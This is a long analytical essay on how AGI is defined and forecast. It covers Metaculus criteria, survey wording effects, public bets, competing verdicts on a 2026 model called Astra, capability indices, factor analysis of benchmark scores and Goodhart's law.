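Montezuma's Revenge is hard to learn by trial and error because the player must get past traps and find keys while earning few points to show which actions work. Today's models have done well at other games. Ajeya Cotra reports in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) that Claude Fable finished Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours. But Pokémon and the ARC-AGI-3 games wait for the player to move, while Montezuma's Revenge requires quick reactions, so success at them doesn't show that a model can meet the Atari condition.

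The model car is a more obvious obstacle for the general question. A system that could do all the world's office work but couldn't assemble the car would leave the question unresolved. The two written exams look like much smaller obstacles, since leading models are strong at both kinds of problem.

### How the forecasts have moved

The median is the date by which the forecasters collectively think the chance is 50 per cent.

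| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| By December 2024 | 11 December 2026 | 1 January 2032 |
| By February 2025 | – | 4 April 2030 |
| By July (weak) and August (general) 2025 | 2 May 2027 | July 2032 |
| End of October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | June 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| Between mid-May and late October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |

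The newest Metaculus medians may predate GPT-6 Astra's September 2026 results. The forecasters were far from certain, putting the middle half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029 for weakly general AI, and between March 2028 and October 2036 for general AI.

For a while, the forecast date for the weak target kept moving later. When a trader opened Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the Metaculus median was 18 October 2025. By December 2024, forecasters had moved it to December 2026, about two years away. Ten months later it was still two years away, although AI had improved a great deal.

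Forecasters have usually underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated AI most. AI experts also underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. If people expected too little of AI in general but too much on this question, the most likely explanation is that the details of the criteria are delaying its resolution. Somebody has to test a system on an old Atari game under the right conditions and show that the same system meets all the other criteria.

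The general question's median has moved in both directions. It was January 2032 in the December 2024 Metaculus forecast, April 2030 in the February 2025 forecast, and July 2032 by August 2025. Longterm Wiki recorded a median of September 2032 in March 2026, but later that year it was November 2030. With swings this large, it is unwise to read much into a change of a few months.

### How wording changes the answer

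A survey from 2023 shows how much can depend on the description of the target. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They asked randomly chosen groups about one of two milestones:

- *High-level machine intelligence* arrives when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.
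- *Full automation of labour* arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers.

Both questions were about feasibility, not adoption by employers, and excluded work such as jury service, for which being human is an intrinsic advantage. The researchers' combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labour by 2116.

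The 69-year gap is hard to defend because an occupation is made up of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they should be able to do every occupation too, or be close to it. The 2016 and 2022 surveys also found gaps of more than sixty years.

Grace and colleagues do not know the cause. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about labour, people had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then name an occupation that machines would take over late. Thinking about particular jobs may have made full automation seem further off. People may also have thought of occupations as more physical than tasks, or have pictured employers replacing their staff despite the instruction not to.

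The format of the question also affected the forecasts. Half the researchers gave the year by which a milestone had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of happening. The others gave the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For high-level machine intelligence, the forecast time to a 50 per cent chance was 17 years with the first format and 34 years with the second. Grace and colleagues had no evidence that either was more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The published date of 2047 is therefore partly a compromise between the two formats.

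These forecasts are now out of date. Researchers in the same survey expected AI to need 22 years before it could prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals. By August 2026, according to Planned Obsolescence, AI agents had found formally verified proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions. The gap between the two wordings is still informative because the researchers all answered at the same time and were randomly assigned a question.

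Some prediction market questions are about whether a company will announce AGI, and others are about whether AGI will arrive. In late 2025, The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket gave OpenAI an 11 to 15 per cent chance of announcing AGI in 2026, while traders on Manifold gave even odds of AGI arriving by 2036. These forecasts are compatible because a company can announce AGI before most people think it exists, or build it without announcing it.

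### A milestone that a panel has to recognise

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a far more demanding milestone than Metaculus does. The institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform an employee at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 performance, on at least 90 per cent of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job.
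- Running it costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour.

The forecasters predicted whether and when the panel would agree that such a system existed, rather than directly predicting when it would exist. They gave the chance that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100, and the year they expected this to happen if it did. The median expert put the chance at 80 per cent and the year at 2050, with a quarter of the probability before 2039 and another quarter after 2065. Superforecasters also put the chance at 80 per cent, and their median year was 2047.

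The year 2050 therefore applies only if the panel reaches agreement this century. Multiplying the experts' two medians gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050. The chance would reach 50 per cent around 2057 if the probability between 2050 and 2065 is spread evenly. The headline "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI, by this measure, does not arrive before 2100.

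Asking about the panel's opinion names a judge, but it also makes the results easy to misreport. *Introducing LEAP*, an earlier Forecasting Research Institute report on the same panel, originally blurred the difference between a prediction about what panellists would later judge and a direct prediction about AI. The institute revised the report after readers objected.

The experts' date of 2050 is about twenty years later than the Metaculus median for general AI. The different criteria could easily account for much of the gap, though perhaps not all of it, since different people answered. The Metaculus target includes assembling one model car and passing some exams, which is a much lower bar than the experts' target of beating nine in ten professionals in every office job. The experts may also be too cautious. They expected the longest 80 per cent time horizon at the end of 2026 to be between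 three and four hours, but METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed.

### Do forecasters answer the criteria or the title?

A forecast's title can differ greatly from its criteria. *2025 in AI predictions* records an offer by Victor Taelin, a programmer, to bet up to 100,000 that the company HOC would have AGI by the end of 2025. Taelin defined AGI as an algorithm that proves theorems in a proof assistant as competently as Taelin does, so anyone who read the offer without that definition would have misunderstood the bet.

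Metaculus scores forecasts against a question's resolution criteria, so a careful forecaster ought to ignore the title. Some people clearly read the criteria. One trader in Manifold's market on weak AGI bet against it because of the Montezuma's Revenge and unified-system requirements.

But others seem to have the title in mind. In October 2025, the page for the weak question listed factors that users thought would affect the date. They included a war over Taiwan, export controls on chips, delays in connecting data centres to the grid, and agents that can reliably carry out more than 50 steps. None concerned the Atari game, the SAT or any other condition. These factors would make more sense for a question about AI progress in general, but few people had voted on them, so this is only a hint.

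The medians for related questions are also hard to reconcile. Metaculus forecasters expected the first superintelligent AI 28.1 months after weak AGI. Their median for weak AGI was September 2027, which puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before their median for a general AI that can pass a long Turing test and build a model car. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. A superintelligence might also lack the robotic hands needed to build the car. Still, it would be odd to expect superintelligence so soon after a system that had only passed an exam and explored 24 rooms of a game. The forecast makes more sense if people read "weak AGI" as the name of something much more impressive.

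The forecasts probably mix two readings of the question, one based on its title and one on its criteria, in proportions nobody has measured. Metaculus could run a simple test by giving one random group of forecasters the title and the criteria, and another group the same criteria under a neutral title. If the groups' medians differed, the title would be affecting the forecasts.

### From the proxy to general intelligence

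Suppose that forecasters have answered the criteria. A reader who cares about general intelligence still has to convert their answer. Let P mean that some system meets the criteria by a date t, and let G mean that general intelligence, in whatever sense the reader intends, exists by the same date. Then

Pr(G by t) = Pr(G | P) × Pr(P) + Pr(G | not P) × Pr(not P)

Pr(G | P) is the chance of general intelligence by that date if a system has met the criteria by then, and Pr(G | not P) is the chance if none has. If the chance of P is even and the conditional chances are 0.6 and 0.05, the chance of general intelligence by that date is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.325, or about one in three.

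The same conditional chances can be applied to the Metaculus forecast for general AI.

| Date | Chance that a system meets the criteria | Chance of general intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | 25% | 19% |
| November 2030 | 50% | 32.5% |
| October 2036 | 75% | 46% |

On these assumptions, the probability of general intelligence reaches 50 per cent some time after October 2036, at least six years later than the median for the proxy. The assumptions are only illustrative, and the conditional probabilities would probably rise over time, because by 2036 other developers would have had years to build on the system that first met the criteria. If the two conditional probabilities had risen to 0.8 and 0.1 by then, the probability of general intelligence by October 2036 would be 62.5 per cent.

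The difference between the two conditional chances determines how much the chance of general intelligence (G) changes when the forecast for the proxy (P) changes. Here the difference is 0.55, so if the chance of P rises by 20 percentage points, the chance of G rises by 11. If the two conditional chances were equal, news about the proxy would not change the chance of G.

Pr(G | P) is much harder to estimate than Pr(P). Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is one rough attempt. Traders gave a 76 per cent chance that the AI that settles the general question will not be general enough for the market's creator to comfortably call it AGI. Putting the remaining 24 per cent into the formula lowers the result from 0.325 to 0.145. However, the market was tiny and depended on one person's judgment. It also covered only the system that meets the criteria, so it leaves out the chance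 that a better one would exist by the same date.

Conditional forecasts are difficult in general. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on traditional questions, but did significantly worse on conditional ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Researchers can score most conditional forecasts once the condition has come true, but they can't score Pr(G | P) without first agreeing on a test for G, so no forecaster can build a track record on it.

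The formula also assumes that forecasters based their forecasts on the question's criteria. If some based them on its title instead, the published 50 per cent is already partly an estimate of general intelligence, and discounting it again would make the result too low. A reader can't correct for this without knowing how many forecasters did so.

### Two attempts to settle predictions

In December 2024 Gary Marcus made a bet with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, they list ten tasks.

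| Level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adults | Follow a new film, know when to laugh and answer questions about it; understand a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts; learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours |
| Experts | Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases; write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
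| The most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-calibre books; write Oscar-calibre screenplays; make Nobel-calibre discoveries; turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check |

If AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. A panel that both accept will decide. Ten completely separate systems would not count, but some tailoring to each task is allowed. The panel may also count a task that nobody has attempted, if it thinks AI could have done it with about a million dollars' worth of computing and ten weeks of one person's work.

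Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence that AI had become general. Failure would be much weaker evidence that it had not. Because AI can miss only two tasks, it must do at least one of these three: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write an Oscar-calibre screenplay or make a Nobel-calibre discovery. A system that did the other seven perfectly would lose the bet, even though hardly any human could match it. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* makes a similar complaint, arguing that independent judges of AI keep raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

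For this bet, Pr(G | P) is high and Pr(G | not P) may be far from zero. In January 2025, 54 forecasters answering Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Brundage a 17 per cent chance. If the two conditional probabilities were 0.9 and 0.3, general intelligence would have a 40 per cent chance of arriving by the end of 2027, and more than half of that would come from cases in which Brundage loses. Low odds on a very hard target are therefore a poor reason to dismiss the possibility of AGI.

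The bet is still open. In August 2026, Marcus wrote in *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra* that he expected Astra to score less than five out of ten, but the bet allows more than one system. The terms have also changed. The mathematical task originally covered arbitrary proofs. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns, the two bettors narrowed it to 20 papers that rely on results already in formal libraries, or close to them, and required success on all 20.

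Cotra's forecasts for 2026 are less ambitious and easier to check. In January, Cotra chose an easier and a harder task in each of five areas. The forecasts gave AI about an 80 per cent chance of doing each easier task by the end of the year and about a 20 per cent chance of doing each harder one. Those odds imply about five successes out of ten. In August, Cotra went through the list with help from two AI models.

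| Area | Easier task | Verdict | Harder task | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Playing games | Play Pokémon as well as a ten-year-old | Done | Match a top player with 50 hours' practice at Slay the Spire 2 | Not done |
| Logistics | Organise a child's birthday party | Unclear | Organise a wedding for 100 guests | Not done |
| Video | Make a coherent four-minute film | Close | Make a festival-quality film of over ten minutes | Not done |
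| Designing games | Make a passable visual novel | Probably done | Make an excellent text adventure or visual novel | Not done |
| Mathematics | Solve the hardest problem in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad | Done | Write a paper fit for a top journal or conference | Ambiguous |

The last task was hard to judge because it required both producing new mathematics and writing a paper about it. AI agents had by then done the mathematics, and Cotra at first counted the prediction as settled. Several people replied that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper without help. Cotra had mainly been thinking about the mathematics, so considers the milestone beaten "in spirit", but its wording requires a paper. A platform paying out on the result would have to choose between the two readings.

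Even the birthday party is hard to judge. Current agents seem able to do every component, but Cotra found no documented case of one organising the whole event. The Marcus–Brundage judges could still decide that it was feasible, but a question that requires a public demonstration would stay open, much as the Atari condition has.

Overall, Cotra thinks AI is reaching these milestones 30 to 50 per cent faster than expected, but does not automatically raise the odds on far more extreme outcomes, such as AI becoming more valuable to a leading AI company than its human technical staff. One reason is that Cotra chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks tend to be easier for AI. The same bias affects any forecasting question with precise resolution criteria. Developers can usually train a model to meet conditions that strangers can check, so AI may reach the target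 well before it can do the vaguer work the target was meant to represent.

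## Do different measures agree about the same AI system?

In September 2026 people applied several of these measures to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and reached opposite conclusions. At the launch on 3 September, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people looking back would probably date the creation of AGI to "about this time", and perhaps to this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted on X that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's own launch posts listed benchmark results and never used the term, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026).

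The AGI Society, which runs a research conference on the subject, objected that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web reports that Brockman did use a definition, "systems generally smarter than humans", but that doesn't specify a test either. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman called AGI an "almost blurry" idea and said that one of three models (the previous one, Astra, or the next one) would cross most people's threshold for it. His prediction is about how people will use the word, and it could come true without Astra passing any particular test.

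In March, Huang had defined AGI to the podcaster Lex Fridman as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the September post didn't mention this condition, and nobody had shown that Astra met it. Gary Marcus replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and asked whether Nvidia had a financial incentive to declare AGI. Nvidia had sold the chips that trained Astra and had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February, so it did have an incentive.

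### Passed, failed and never taken

On 10 September, AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) compared Astra's published results with tests that researchers have proposed since Turing. Few of those tests produce a clear pass or fail. OpenAI reported that Astra scored 97.6 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics), 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0 (operating a computer), 59.3 per cent on Agents' Last Exam (office tasks) and 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench (multi-step workflows). Nobody has set an AGI threshold for any of these four benchmarks, so Astra could neither pass nor fail them as tests of AGI.

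Other tests had no result for Astra. The AGI Society could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and the Lovelace Test. To pass the Lovelace Test, a machine must create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Some other proposed tests require a body. In the coffee test, suggested by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, which Astra could attempt only if somebody connected it to a robot.

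Evidence from one model doesn't automatically count for another, even when the same company built both. Within days of the launch, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. A more capable internal model found the proof, and Astra turned it into a form a computer could check. The AGI Society therefore treats the discovery as evidence of what OpenAI can build rather than what Astra can do.

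The table adds results from other sources, including some from earlier sections.

| Measure | Astra's result | What follows about AGI |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7 or 99.9 per cent, depending on the harness | Near-perfect at best, but ARC Prize says this is not proof |
| Marcus–Brundage list | One or two of ten tasks, by Marcus's estimate | Well short of the required eight |
| Forrester's 2025 criteria | Just over the line on two of three | Forrester says yes |
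| Remote Labor Index | About 21 per cent of projects | No declared threshold |
| Turing test | No result; GPT-4.5 passed a five-minute version | No verdict |
| Thirty-three researchers' battery | No published score | No verdict |

The two clearest verdicts are the least independent. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* (2026) reports Marcus's estimate, which is one person's judgment, and Marcus has a bet on the outcome. The consultancy Forrester judged Astra by its own definition, though it had published that definition a year before the model appeared. Forrester defines AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools.

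Forrester gave Astra credit for building tools because it wrote its own Python libraries while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games. Forrester also gave it credit for learning, but "just barely", because what Astra learned disappeared at the end of each run. Collaboration was the weakest of the three. Forrester still declared AGI because the first of its four stages requires a system to be effective only within a specific domain and under close supervision. That requirement is hard to reconcile with the words "autonomously" and "across domains" in Forrester's own definition. A stricter reader could accept all of Forrester's observations and still conclude that Astra is not AGI.

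Benchmarks can also disagree about which model is ahead. TechSpot (2026) reported that Astra had near-perfect scores on several tests but trailed Claude in other areas. AI researcher Toby Walsh told Information Age (2026) that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of general intelligence, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI because it is general.

The economist Basil Halperin looks for signs of AGI in the bond market instead. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, so expectations of fast growth should push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). Halperin's rule of thumb, in Roytburg's article, is that each extra percentage point of growth adds about one point to real rates. Those rates have risen three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little. Halperin also cites a finding by Isaiah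 Andrews and Maryam Farboodi that long-term Treasury yields have fallen by an average of more than a tenth of a point around major model releases.

Interest rates have the advantage of being hard for an AI company to game, but they measure what investors expect to happen to the economy. They could stay low after AGI arrives if investors failed to recognise it or businesses were slow to use it.

### One claim under five definitions

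Reporters and analysts chose their tests for Astra in different ways. Aguilera Briones tried to make such comparisons systematic in June 2026 with a procedure called DAF-AGI, the Definitional Alignment Framework for AGI. It groups definitions into five families by what they count as an achievement, then marks an example from each family high, partial or low on five questions:

- Can people turn the definition into a test whose result they would agree on?
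- Does it require breadth that a claimant can't adjust after seeing the results?
- Does it say whether the system must set its own goals?
- Does it specify the people or standard to compare the system with?
- Does it keep the same meaning when somebody revises it?

There is no total score. A separate record shows who wrote the definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it and who may change it.

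The test claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones wrote it to represent a common argument and did not attribute it to anyone in particular.

| Family | Example | Verdict on the claim, from 2024–2025 evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people at a chosen set of tasks | Can certify it |
| Economic | OpenAI's charter | Undecided, for lack of evidence about replaced workers |
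| Capability levels | Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI | Does not certify it; systems were only "Emerging" |
| Psychometric | The thirty-three researchers' battery | Does not certify it; memory was too weak |
| Skill acquisition | Chollet's ARC-AGI tests | Does not certify it; the best 2025 contest entry solved 24 per cent |

The performance family was the only one that could certify the claim, but it had the worst marks. It got a partial on the first question and lows on the other four, because a claimant can choose the tasks after finding out what the system does well. The psychometric and skill-acquisition families had the best marks, with three highs and two partials each.

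The claim sounds stronger than it is because it combines parts of two definitions. "A well-educated adult" suggests the battery, which requires a system to match that adult in every domain. "Many cognitive tasks" comes from the performance family, whose condition is much easier to meet. A system that beat the adult at 90 tasks out of 100 but forgot every conversation overnight would satisfy the claim's wording and fail the battery.

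These marks do not prove the stricter definitions are right. Someone who thinks expert work across many fields is enough for AGI could reply that passing a test of long-term memory should not be required. Aguilera Briones accepts this as a legitimate argument about which definition to adopt, and asks only that people make it openly. The five questions are also suited to settling public disputes, so a forecaster might reasonably mark the same definitions differently.

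A bigger limitation is that Aguilera Briones did all the work alone. The disagreement remained under a different grouping, which split the definitions into output-based and capacity-based ones, but Aguilera Briones drew up both groupings, and both separate output from capacity. A real test would involve giving the definitions to several independent raters and measuring how often their marks agree.

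Astra would change at least one row of the table. The 24 per cent for skill acquisition came from a 2025 contest, and Astra has come close to a full score on a later test in the same series. The psychometric row can't be updated until someone publishes a new score. The two families might well agree about Astra, but nobody has the evidence yet.

### Two answers from similar evidence

Before Astra existed, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin and colleagues had already argued that language models are generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. Their *Nature* comment from early 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, cited GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test and gold-medal results at the International Mathematical Olympiad. They think general intelligence requires enough breadth and depth, but not perfection, mastery of every field or a humanlike way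 of thinking. No individual person can do everything that people can do, so they think it unfair to demand this of a machine.

In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd responded to similar claims on X about GPT-5.3 and Claude, and concluded that AI did not yet meet any of four prominent definitions: Levels of AGI, the thirty-three researchers' battery, OpenAI's economic definition, and Geoffrey Hinton's, which requires AI to be at least as good as humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

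Much of the disagreement is about which people to compare AI with. Chen and colleagues compare it with an individual, who is good at some things and hopeless at others. Todd thinks beating a randomly selected person isn't very interesting, because employers hire specialists. A model that writes better code than most nurses and knows more medicine than most programmers does well in the first comparison, but it may still be worse than either group at their own job.

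Todd prefers the higher bar because AI that could do almost everything people do would be more like adding workers, whereas narrower AI remains a tool that makes people more productive. AI could meet a lenient definition without causing any of the economic upheaval that many people expect from AGI.

However, Todd also has an objection that doesn't depend on specialists. The models were worse than almost everyone at some ordinary things, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, running a vending machine while somebody tries to scam them, and learning from more than about a week of experience. It's reasonable to excuse a machine that can't compose a symphony because no human can do everything, but that is a weak excuse for failing at things nearly every adult can do.

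That list is getting shorter. Todd included Pokémon, which Claude Fable has since finished, and clumsy web navigation. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 scored 65.7 per cent and took about 75 minutes. This makes Chen and colleagues' conclusion easier to defend for Astra than for the models they wrote about. The weak point is still learning over long periods, which no published result shows Astra doing as people do.

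Brockman and Todd both judge the complete system when assessing such learning. Brockman told Stratechery that it is a detail whether a model stores memories in its weights or writes them on a scratchpad, as long as the system learns from its user and adapts. Todd adds that if nobody has yet built the software a model needs, AGI does not yet exist. The thirty-three researchers disagree with both and switch off external tools in their test battery.

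Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue more broadly, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* and in *Nature*, that such claims confuse high benchmark scores, which developers can often game, with real-world flexibility. This is a question of construct validity, and more scores of the same kind can't settle it. One approach is to examine what a large collection of scores has in common.

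### One scale for models and benchmarks

No model has taken every benchmark, and 60 per cent on a hard test may be a better result than 90 per cent on an easy one. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, deals with both problems by estimating the ability of the models and the difficulty of the benchmarks at the same time. Ho, Denain and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025):

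predicted score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. σ is the logistic function from METR's time-horizon curve. When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, the predicted score is 50 per cent. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that bring the predictions closest to all the published scores.

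Suppose an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0, a hard one has a difficulty of 3, and α is 1 for both. A model with a capability of 1 should score 73 per cent on the easy benchmark and 12 per cent on the hard one. A second model has taken only the hard benchmark and scored 27 per cent, which corresponds to a capability of 2. The formula predicts that it would score 88 per cent on the easy one. This lets Epoch compare models that have never taken the same test, provided that other models link the tests.

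The scale has no natural zero. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so Epoch fixes the numbers by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scores resemble IQ scores but aren't measured relative to people, and no value on the scale represents human level.

The formula also assumes that a single number can describe each model. For example, two benchmarks, one for coding and one for vision, might both have a difficulty of 0. If one model scores 88 per cent on coding and 50 on vision, and another does the reverse, the best fit gives both models a capability of 0.8 and a predicted score of 69 per cent on each test. The index would rank them as equals, although a customer who needed help with photographs would find the second model much better.

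The formula also does not remove differences in testing conditions. Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, 99.9 and 62.7 per cent, come from different conditions. If the benchmark had an α of 1, the higher score alone would put Astra's capability 6.4 units above the estimate from the lower score alone. That gap is larger than the one between models that score 5 and 95 per cent on the same test. Anyone compiling such an index therefore has to choose a harness before applying the formula.

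The index does agree with METR's time horizons about the pace of progress. *METR Time Horizons* reports that both measures began to rise roughly twice as fast in 2024. The post uses the index as a check because METR's tasks are mostly coding, which AI companies work especially hard to improve. The agreement makes it less likely that the acceleration was specific to METR's tasks. It is weaker evidence of faster progress toward general intelligence, because a new training method could have raised both measures by improving performance on the kinds of task that appear in benchmarks.

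Even measures from the same suite can disagree about a model. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that Claude Opus 4.6 seemed to rise well above the earlier trend on METR's 50 per cent horizon but stayed close to it on the 80 per cent horizon. Some suspected measurement noise in the 50 per cent figure.

### Why scores rise together

Factor analysis, which psychologists used to find *g* in people, also finds a strong common factor in AI benchmark scores. In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another. A single factor accounted for 85 per cent of the variance, a larger share than *g* typically accounts for in people. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto applied a related technique to a smaller set of public models, and the first component explained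 about 80 per cent of the variance.

Some analyses find that more than one factor is needed. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues studied 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors described the results better than one: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling. The number of factors depends partly on which tests and models are included. One-factor and multi-factor findings can also be compatible, since narrower factors may correlate with each other, as they do in people.

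"Variance explained" has a precise meaning. If k tests all correlate with one another at r, the first component accounts for this share of the total variance:

share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

If every pair of twelve tests has a correlation of 0.8, the first component accounts for 9.8/12, or 82 per cent, of the variance. With a correlation of 0.4, it accounts for 45 per cent. A large first component therefore means that models which do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but it doesn't explain why.

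In children aged five to fifteen, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words, not because both depend on a shared ability. Release date could similarly make AI models' scores on different measures correlate, because newer models tend to have more computing power and data.

This effect can be strong. Suppose that each new generation of models improves equally on twelve tests, and that scores on different tests are uncorrelated within a generation. If the standard deviation between generations is twice that within them, any two tests will correlate at 2²/(2² + 1²) = 0.8 across all the models. The first component will then explain 82 per cent of the variance, about as much as in the real studies. Among models of a single generation, it would explain only about 8 per cent, or one twelfth, because the tests would be unrelated.

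Quantities that aren't abilities can follow the same trend. *METR Time Horizons* notes that time horizons, effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and AI companies' revenue were all growing about tenfold a year, and describes the match as "a bit suspicious". If a researcher added revenue to the list of tests, it would probably correlate with the common factor too.

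Factor analysis can't detect an ability that everyone has or a weakness that every model shares. The common factor could be very strong even if every model scored zero on long-term storage.

### Telling a general ability from a general trend

Comparing models of the same age with similar training budgets is one way to separate the two explanations. If the models that are unusually good at mathematics are also unusually good at planning and vision, a difference in budget can't be the reason. Ilić found a correlation of 0.49 between a model's size and its score on the common factor, so size accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in that score (0.49² ≈ 0.24).

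The remaining three quarters may still reflect training, because a small recent model can be trained on far more data than a large old one. Many models on public leaderboards are also modified copies of the same few originals, so 1,232 models provide much less independent evidence than 1,232 people would.

Matching models by training compute can also remove too much of the variation between them. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, the main components of ability rise steadily with the logarithm of training compute. Perhaps extra compute improves a model's general ability to think, which then raises every score. Comparing only models with equal compute would hide that improvement. If scores still correlated among matched models, that would support a general ability, but the lack of a correlation would not rule one out.

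New tests could provide a second kind of evidence. Researchers could estimate each model's capability from existing benchmarks, use the estimate to predict its results on private tasks of an unfamiliar kind, and compare those predictions with ones based only on release date and training compute. If the capability estimates predicted the results much better, the common factor would contain information about the models beyond the general trend. The private tasks would have to differ substantially from the existing benchmarks, since new coding problems would mostly show that skill on one set of coding problems carries over to another.

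A developer could test whether a model's skills depend on a shared ability by giving some copies of the model extra training in mathematics and other copies the same amount of unrelated training. If the copies trained in mathematics also improved at planning a journey or learning a new game, the training would have strengthened something those tasks share. If they improved only at mathematics, that would suggest the skills are separate. Public scores can't be used to test this, because companies usually improve many parts of a model between releases. The developer would need to check that the mathematics data contained no travel plans or games, and to repeat the experiment with other subjects, because two skills could be linked without all skills sharing a common ability.

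## What is gained and lost by stipulating a target?

Researchers can set a target without first finding out whether a shared ability lies behind AI models' scores. Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, treats this as a reason to want operational definitions of AGI. Engineers can predict a rocket's path because physicists had already worked out the laws of motion, but developers of modern AI usually start without such a theory. They choose a benchmark, try many methods, and keep the ones that raise the score, often without knowing why they work. Benchmarks based on an operational definition of AGI could therefore produce progress even though nobody has a theory of intelligence.

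The lack of a test can hold a field back. Nguyen suggests that AI systems may still be poor at learning continually over long periods partly because there are no strong benchmarks for it.

A declared target also lets people settle claims. ARC Prize and its critics agree that Astra scored 99.9 per cent, though they disagree about what the score means. Declaring a target makes results from different years comparable, as with METR's time horizons. When two people disagree about a verdict, they can identify which part of the target each would change, such as the tasks or the threshold. This is easier to discuss than whether a machine is "really" intelligent.

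Nguyen's argument is stronger for building AI than for judging it. A benchmark can help developers find better methods even if it is a mediocre proxy, but concluding that a system is AGI requires a good proxy. Nguyen doesn't extend the argument to safety, where developers have to know what a system will refrain from doing in untested situations. Nguyen thinks this requires clear concepts and scientific understanding as well as scores.

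### What happens when developers aim at the score

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. A score usually reflects both the ability of interest and other things that tend to accompany it. Developers who try hard to raise the score may improve only those other things.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, studied this on Chatbot Arena, a website where anyone can enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site calculates each model's strength from the votes, using the Bradley–Terry formula:

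P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j)

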